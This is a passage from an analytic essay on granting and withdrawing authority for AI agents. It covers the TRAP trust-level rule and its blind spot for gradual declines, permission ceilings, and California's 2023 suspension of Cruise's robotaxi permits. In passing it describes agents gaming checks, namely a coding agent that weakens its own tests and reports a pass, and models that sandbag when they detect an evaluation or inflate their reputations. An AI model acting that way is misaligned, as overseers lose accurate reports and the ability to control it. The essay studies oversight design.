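| 4 | 0.299 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.240 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.240 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

No single step exceeds 0.10, so under TRAP the agent keeps level 3 and can still overwrite the budget. It would keep level 3 even if its score then fell to zero in small steps.

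Monitoring the agent more often can make the rule less protective, because the rule responds to the size of each drop between readings. If a decline takes five minutes, readings five minutes apart show one large drop, and the agent loses its access. With readings every minute, the same decline appears as five small drops, none large enough to trigger the cut.

Smoothing the score can have the same effect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that agents build up reputations that determine how much others entrust to them. It suggests damping changes in reputation so that tasks don't pass back and forth between barely qualified agents. It also suggests cancelling an agent's tokens if its reputation drops suddenly. These suggestions can conflict. If a damped score moves only a fifth of the way towards each new reading, a collapse from 0.535 to 0.24 lowers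 it by 0.059 at first and by less each time after that, so a rule like TRAP's would never trigger.

Two agents in the same condition can have different levels of authority. In one of Shihab and colleagues' tests, two agents both scored 0.536, but one was at level 0 and the other at level 3 because their scores had followed different paths. If the scores stayed there, the agent at level 0 would climb to level 2 within six readings and then stop. An operator who sees only the level can't tell an agent's condition.

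### What the simulation found

Shihab and colleagues generated 100 artificial records of 100 readings each. In every record, the agent is stable for 40 readings, performs badly for 20 and then recovers. They ran each policy on the same 100 records, so no policy had easier cases than another. They counted how many of the 20 bad readings occurred while the agent had excess authority, meaning a higher level than the one that matched its current score.

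When the decline was abrupt, TRAP lowered the agent's level immediately in all 100 records. The symmetric rule acted two intervals later and lowered the level only one step at a time.

TRAP also produced the first rise sooner after recovery began, in 10.7 intervals on average compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule, even though TRAP is meant to restore authority slowly. The two rules tied in 65 of the 99 records where both produced a rise, and TRAP was faster in the other 34. In those 34, TRAP had probably dropped the agent to a lower level, where the first rise requires a lower score. The measure stops at the first rise, so it doesn't show that the agent regained its old level sooner. A drawback of the early rises is that trust was still below 0.60 for 55.5% of TRAP's rises during recovery, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule.

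Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over several intervals. They already knew TRAP can't lower a level without a sharp drop and wanted to measure how much that mattered. The table gives the average number of bad intervals, out of 20, with excess authority.

| Decline spread over | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
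| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

Under a gradual decline, TRAP was about as protective as never changing the level. In the slower declines it was slightly worse, because it had promoted a few agents just before they deteriorated. TRAP's figure improves in the last row only because a slower decline takes longer to bring the score below the agent's level.

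All of these signals were synthetic. Shihab and colleagues ran no agent, and the levels carried no real permissions, so an interval of excess authority could represent a harmless calendar lookup or a deleted database. The measure also uses TRAP's own score to define how much authority an agent deserves. The exact averages are therefore weak evidence about real deployments. The failure under gradual decline is a firmer result because it follows from the rule itself.

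This failure is also plausible in practice. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) cites research suggesting that agents can become less safe as they accumulate ordinary experience in memory. Such a change could easily be too slow to produce a sharp drop.

One fix is to make the level depend on how low the score is as well as how fast it falls. Capping the agent at the level its score matches would eliminate excess authority by definition, but the agent would then lose level 3 when its score dipped from 0.501 to 0.499, and it would need three readings of 0.55 to get it back. It might be better to keep TRAP's immediate response to sharp drops and add the symmetric rule's slower response to low scores. Shihab and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't tested it.

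Other proposals restrict agents for poor results, no matter how slowly those results got worse. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which concerns agents that repair computer networks, demotes an agent when its failure rate for one category of incident exceeds a threshold within a set period. A rule can therefore restrict quickly and restore slowly without having TRAP's weakness.

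### Why authority should rise more slowly than it falls

*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems within approved limits, has software restrict an agent's authority automatically but requires people to confirm any expansion. It argues that a needless restriction is recoverable, whereas an agent with too much authority may do irreversible harm. An improvement in the agent's scores also may not carry over to other conditions.

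A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that restricting the office agent needlessly would cost $1,000 in delayed work, and that leaving it unrestricted when it is faulty would cost $50,000. If *p* is the probability that the agent is faulty, restricting it is the cheaper choice when

*p* × 50,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000,

which means when *p* exceeds about 2%. One bad incident can easily raise *p* above that. Getting it back below 2% takes much more evidence, so a single threshold leads to both quick restriction and slow restoration.

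The argument is weaker when a restriction is expensive. If stopping a bank's fraud-screening agent would also cost $50,000, the threshold rises to 50%. Backup processes like those that banks are reportedly testing would lower the threshold.

Proposals differ on how slowly to restore authority. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. If a cycle lasts two weeks, reaching the top tier takes at least 32 weeks. TRAP requires only three readings for each level, so if readings come every second, an agent could regain two levels in six seconds. Anyone adopting TRAP has to space the readings far enough apart for each to contain new evidence.

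*HAIF* lets any team member trigger a demotion without formal approval, much as Microsoft lets an agent's sponsor disable it. It also calls for immediate demotion when the team no longer has the capacity to check the agent's work. This is sensible because an agent can't keep justifying its level if nobody checks its work, even if it hasn't made a mistake.

### A limit that good performance can't raise

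Gradual promotion leaves open how far an agent may eventually rise. Zhang and Zhang argue that an operator may reward good performance with more authority only beneath a ceiling that no performance can raise. When the user grants access, she fixes the ceiling *B*, the full set of effects the agent could ever be allowed to produce. If the software later proposes to activate a set of permissions *P*, the agent receives only

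*P* ∩ *B*,

the permissions that are in both sets.

The office agent's ceiling might include the calendar, the shared documents and the code repository. A good record could then earn it the right to push code without approval, but it could get access to payroll only if the manager issued a new grant. Microsoft's network agents have a similar ceiling, and can't earn permission to write to production.

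Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if a separate monitor controls every protected action, correctly predicts the effects and is protected from tampering by the agent. Their paper presents a formal model and no measurements. They acknowledge that the ceiling is hard to choose, because a high one gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work.

An agent can also change so much that its record no longer describes it. Zhang and Zhang would therefore have the user specify in advance which changes leave a grant in force. For example, replacing the agent's model might suspend the grant, even if the agent requests nothing beyond the ceiling. Under TRAP, the new model would inherit the old one's level and keep it unless its score dropped sharply.

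*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* makes a related distinction between evidence that is valid and evidence that still applies. Suppose a trading agent passed its tests in a calm market that is then severely disrupted. The test results are still valid, but they no longer support letting the agent trade alone. The system could lower the agent's trading limits or require approval for each order, even though the agent has made no mistake. The agent can regain its authority, up to a fixed ceiling, when conditions change back or new tests cover the disrupted market. An advantage over TRAP's single score is that an operator can see which evidence supported each permission. So far the idea has been tried only with a simulated broker, and somebody has to list in advance which conditions each test depends on.

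The same distinction raises a problem for the highest level in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, where an agent may refine its own operating procedures. The agent earns that level using the old procedures, so once it changes them, part of the evidence for its promotion may no longer apply.

### Who measures trust

TRAP takes its trust estimate as given, so its rule can be no more reliable than that estimate. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent's test results, error rates and history often come from the same session that would benefit from more authority. A coding agent that runs its own tests could weaken them and then report a pass. Such evidence may still help an operator decide what a well-behaved agent should do next, but it doesn't protect against a compromised one. For that, they want at least one piece of evidence that the agent can't produce itself, such as an independent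 evaluation or a fresh human approval.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it during the current period of AI development, because a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. That possibility is a reason not to rely on a model's own judgement about how much authority it should have, since a model with flawed values could sincerely report that it deserves more. The constitution guides the model's behaviour but doesn't limit what its credentials allow.

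*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a system in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. Its main measure is the correction rate, the share of the agent's outputs that a person had to correct, though human reviewers aren't fully reliable. The system promotes the agent only if a person authorises the change and the rate is both low and lower than it was three review periods earlier. It demotes the agent automatically if the rate later rises too far.

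Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. If a correction rate fell in the same way, the agent would seem to have improved even though only the reviewers had changed.

If promotion requires improvement, an agent that never needed a correction could never be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall any further, while an agent that started badly could be. An operator would do better to drop this condition for agents whose correction rate is already very low.

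Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally inserting known mistakes into the agent's outputs to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. The results can also be used to correct the agent's measured error rate. If a reviewer corrects 4% of the agent's outputs and catches eight of ten planted mistakes, the true error rate is probably near 5%, but if she catches only two, it is probably near 20%. This correction works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and ten are too few for a precise estimate.

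Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, a company developing such a system. Their small pilot used another AI model to rate the quality of answers. The pilot didn't test whether the promotion rule selects agents that deserve more autonomy.

### Whether good conduct on small tasks predicts conduct on large ones

Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A cautious manager who gives a new agent only easy work would produce the same record without any scheming by the agent.

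The amounts at stake matter too. Suppose an agent has correctly issued 500 refunds of $20 each, $10,000 in total. A single wrong payment of $50,000 would cost five times as much as all those refunds combined. Even if large payments were no harder than small ones, a few hundred clean tasks can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, as the calculation for OpenAI's replays showed.

One remedy is to keep separate records for separate kinds of work. Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing a single reputation score with a portfolio of credentials for specific skills. *Soei* (2026) proposes granting coding agents autonomy for one class of task at a time and withdrawing it when results get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

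Separate records don't help with situations the agent has never faced. Zhang and Zhang note that competence at a task doesn't show that an agent resists prompt injection. An operator who wants to know how the agent would respond to attacks has to try some in a test environment.

Tests are also limited because the agent may behave differently when the stakes are real. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models recognised that they were being evaluated, or performed worse on purpose. If a model can tell a small trial from an important job, good conduct in the trial is weaker evidence about the job. Neither Tomašev and colleagues nor Zhang and Zhang measure how well an agent's record on small tasks predicts its conduct on large ones. Until someone does, it seems wise to base promotion on tasks that closely resemble those the agent would take on next. It also seems wise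 to follow Tomašev and colleagues' advice to grant access for high-stakes work only for the task at hand, with human approval where appropriate, even if the agent has a good reputation.

### People's trust after a failure

People may still be reluctant to use an agent after software restores its permissions. Tomašev and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that people can quickly lose trust in automation after an unexpected error. Weber and Taneja cite a study by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who concluded that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Lee and See found that trust also returns slowly after a fault.

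People's trust thus seems to fall quickly and recover slowly, somewhat like a level under TRAP. But TRAP doesn't require anyone to find the cause of a failure, so the office agent could regain a level just because its next few tasks were easy. If a manager keeps checking the agent's edits until she learns why it overwrote the budget, her trust may be better calibrated than its level under the rule.

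Gradual declines are also harder for people to catch because, as Lee and See warn, people may check a highly trusted agent less often. TRAP would be most useful for catching declines that people tend to miss, but it misses gradual ones too.

Showing people the agent's level could make their trust less accurate. In the example with five small steps, a manager would still see "level 3" when the score had fallen to 0.24, and she might reasonably assume nothing was wrong. After a sudden failure and a full recovery, she would see "level 2" for an agent whose score was as good as before. She would learn more from the score and a short list of recent errors.

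Shihab and colleagues' simulation had no human participants, so it can't show whether graded permissions help people match their trust in an agent to its record. A direct test would give some people an agent with graded permissions and others one with fixed permissions. It would vary the agent's reliability both suddenly and gradually, then compare how often people checked the agent's work with how often the agent was wrong.

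## California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits

Shihab and colleagues tested their authorization levels only in a simulation, but California uses something similar on public roads. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run self-driving cars there. The type of permit determines whether a person must sit behind the wheel and whether the company may charge for rides. In October 2023 the DMV suspended two of the permits held by Cruise, a robotaxi company about 80% owned by General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

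### Three levels of access to the road

In 2023, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) and a companion article on deployment provided for three permits.

| Permit | Who watches the car | Fares | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | a trained driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over | none | $5 million in insurance or equivalent; earlier tests in controlled conditions |
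| Driverless testing | staff who monitor the car remotely | none | the same, plus notice to local authorities, a two-way communication link and a plan for dealing with police |
| Deployment | depends on the car | allowed | enough testing to satisfy the DMV that the cars are safe; a data recorder; a description of how the car stops safely after a failure |

Each permit also had a scope. The company told the DMV the areas, types of road and weather in which its cars were designed to drive themselves. To deploy the cars, it had to certify that they couldn't drive themselves outside those conditions. It needed the DMV's approval before deploying cars in a new area or raising their top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

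The DMV's testing rules required companies to report any collision within 10 days and to file a yearly account of the times a person or the car itself had switched off the self-driving system for safety. The deployment rules gave the cars more freedom but required neither report. The Cruise car that dragged the pedestrian was operating under the deployment permit.

### The collision on 2 October

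At about 9:30 p.m. a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk on Market Street and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), the car braked hard to a complete stop. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped.

Cruise later explained that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, although the pedestrian was in front of it. Pulling over makes sense after a side impact, because a car left in a traffic lane is a hazard. The technology blogger Luu writes, in notes on an investigation by Cruise's lawyers, that the car was programmed to move as far as 100 feet. It stopped early, without detecting that it was dragging someone, because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg and the software attributed the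 difference in wheel speeds to a faulty sensor.

The lawyers also reported that this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. If so, even that long record offered little evidence of how the cars would behave with a person trapped underneath.

### What Cruise told the DMV

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with officials, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates robotaxis. The following sequence of events comes from Luu's notes on the report.

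| October 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | A Cruise director tells colleagues that the car moved after the collision |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the DMV without mentioning the dragging |
| 12:40 p.m. | Safety and engineering staff raise the question of grounding the fleet; the chief executive and chief operating officer say no |
| 10 October | The DMV asks for a more complete video |
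| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |

Cruise and the DMV disagree about the video shown at the briefing. The DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full 45-second version, but that a poor internet connection may have stopped officials from seeing all of it. The firm couldn't establish conclusively which video Cruise had used, and it didn't interview any of the officials.

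More importantly, they agree that Cruise's staff didn't tell the DMV that the car had dragged the pedestrian. More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the briefings. According to Cruise's lawyers, the staff intended to let the "video speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions. Even with a perfect connection, this would have been a poor way to report a serious injury, because it relied on officials noticing the most important fact for themselves.

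The lawyers' findings warrant some caution because Cruise and General Motors were both their clients. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover General Motors' own. Still, the report criticizes Cruise for poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

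### The cars' safety and the company's account

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both how the cars drove and what Cruise had disclosed as reasons for suspending each permit.

| Suspended permit | Reason concerning the cars | Reason concerning Cruise's account |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | their performance showed they weren't safe for public use | Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
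| Driverless testing | safety on the road required an immediate suspension | Cruise's conduct made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public |

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit even though the car in the collision wasn't a test vehicle. Its order reasoned that if one Cruise car couldn't respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, the test cars might have the same weakness, which is a sensible inference when cars share a design.

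Some of the reasons for the suspension are also stronger than others. The dispute over the video weakens the claim that Cruise misrepresented what happened, at least if that means Cruise deliberately showed a shortened version. It doesn't affect the finding in the testing order that Cruise failed to disclose the car's second movement, because Cruise admits that failure. Nor does it affect the concern about the cars' safety, because nobody disputes that the car dragged the pedestrian.

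Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which suggests that Cruise might have kept its permits if it had been candid. The timing offers some support for this, because the DMV had the full video on 13 October and let the cars keep running for another 11 days. It evidently didn't think the dragging alone was reason to stop them that day, but it may have needed the time to investigate. The order lists the car's behaviour as a separate basis for suspension, and a frank briefing on 3 October might have led to an earlier suspension.

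### What Cruise could still do

The suspension took effect immediately, but Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. It could still run its cars on California's roads and collect evidence about a repair, as long as a person was ready to take over. It couldn't run them without a driver or charge passengers for rides in test cars. In the terms used for office agents, this was a restriction and not a complete revocation.

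The DMV's order covered only California. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise voluntarily took its cars off the road in the rest of the United States before the end of October. On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems.

To regain its permits, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies that caused the suspension. The DMV set no time limit. It gave Cruise a list of steps but didn't include them in its public statement. Cruise could also demand a hearing, but the suspension would stay in effect in the meantime. Cruise needed the DMV's approval to return, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when its models were ready to return.

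A successful recall might have resolved the concern about the cars, but it couldn't resolve the one about Cruise's candour. In 2024 Cruise resumed driving in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, with safety drivers in the cars. It never resumed driverless service in California, and in December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. There is therefore no way to know what evidence would have satisfied the DMV.

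### Limits short of a suspension

The 2023 rules let the DMV suspend or revoke a permit, but they didn't describe a milder penalty for a company whose cars drove badly. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that do. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it can now limit a deployment permit in several ways without suspending it:

- reduce the number of cars in an area
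- exclude certain areas, types of road or weather
- shorten the hours of operation
- require a test driver or support staff in the car

The list is not exhaustive. It doesn't mention speed, but California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) includes speed limits among the restrictions the department can impose.

The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can restrict a permit immediately if there is an imminent hazard. To have the restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

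One confusing provision requires a company whose permit has been suspended, revoked or restricted to stop deploying the affected cars until the DMV has verified the company's account of the repair. Taken literally, this means a restriction on night driving would also keep the cars off the road by day. The DMV presumably doesn't intend that, since it would leave little difference between a restriction and a suspension.

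How much a restriction helps depends on the fault. Suppose a fault causes one serious injury every five million miles, and a fleet drives a million miles a month. Halving the fleet reduces the expected rate from one injury every five months to one every ten, but each mile is as dangerous as before. If the fault occurs only in fog, keeping the cars off the road in fog prevents all of those injuries, and the company loses much less business.

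Cruise's problem could have occurred on almost any street at any hour, so limiting where or when its cars drove wouldn't have addressed it well. Requiring a test driver in each car would have worked better, because a driver who knew the car had hit someone could have kept it from moving again. The 2023 suspension left Cruise with almost the same arrangement, but a test-driver requirement under the new rules might have let it keep its paying passengers.

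The 2026 rules are also stricter about how companies move from testing to deployment. Manufacturers of ordinary cars must test for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before applying to deploy. The 2023 rules set no minimum distance. The mileage requirement should catch common faults, but a fault that appears once in five million miles has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 50,000. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

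### Withdrawing access from a moving car

An online service can usually withdraw an agent's access safely by refusing its next request. But a moving car needs something to steer and brake it until it stops, even if its operator has just lost the right to run it. So an operator who receives a suspension order would do better to stop new trips and bring the cars in than to switch off their driving systems.

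Stopping a car also requires judgement. The 2023 deployment rules required companies to explain how a car would stop safely after a failure, including how it would move away from traffic where practicable. The Cruise car was trying to move out of traffic when it dragged the pedestrian, because it had misjudged the collision and chose how to stop on that basis. A separate check for whether the car had hit a person, or a rule that it stay still after any collision until someone had inspected the scene, might have prevented the dragging. Such a rule would sometimes leave cars blocking a lane after a harmless bump.

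A person had very little time to intervene. At 7 miles per hour a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, and because this one started from rest it probably took a few seconds more. According to Luu's notes, a Cruise executive told colleagues that the car had moved before it connected to the staff who assist cars remotely. Those staff had no more chance of stopping the car than Crane had of stopping the deletion of PocketOS's database, and a pedestrian's injuries, unlike deleted data, can't be reversed by restoring a backup.

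Some of the 2026 rules give control to people near the car. Since July 2026, companies that deploy driverless cars have had to ensure that emergency workers can reach remote staff within 30 seconds, and that those staff can immobilise the car or have it moved as directed. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This withdraws access to one place for a limited time and is much faster than a suspension. But a car already inside the area has to drive out, which could be the wrong thing to do if somebody is underneath it.

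### Trust in the permit holder

The California DMV grants permits to companies, so whether it trusts a car depends partly on whether it can trust the people who report on the car. It had no independent recording of the collision and had to ask Cruise for footage. If a company leaves out bad news, its safety data are less reliable in general, including any data it later submits to have a restriction lifted. The DMV said in its order that Cruise's omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars' safety.

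This helps explain why a software repair wouldn't have been enough. According to Fortune, General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees. New managers might have been more candid, but they would have had no record with the DMV, so the agency would have had to check their first reports closely.

Candour also depends on how information moves within a company. On 11 October a Cruise paralegal sent the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a required report that didn't mention the dragging. According to Luu's notes, nobody had told the paralegal to add it. Replacing the chief executive doesn't fix that kind of failure unless the company also changes who checks its reports.

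Regulators can rely less on a company's candour by sharing evidence with each other. Cruise uploaded the full video to NHTSA about two hours after its briefing with the DMV began, so the DMV could have had it that afternoon if NHTSA had passed it on. The 2026 rules require companies with deployed cars to give the DMV the crash reports they file with NHTSA. That wouldn't have been enough here, because Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. After a collision, the DMV can now also demand camera footage. The rules specifically mention the 30 seconds before impact, so an official investigating a case like this one would also have to ask for the seconds afterwards.
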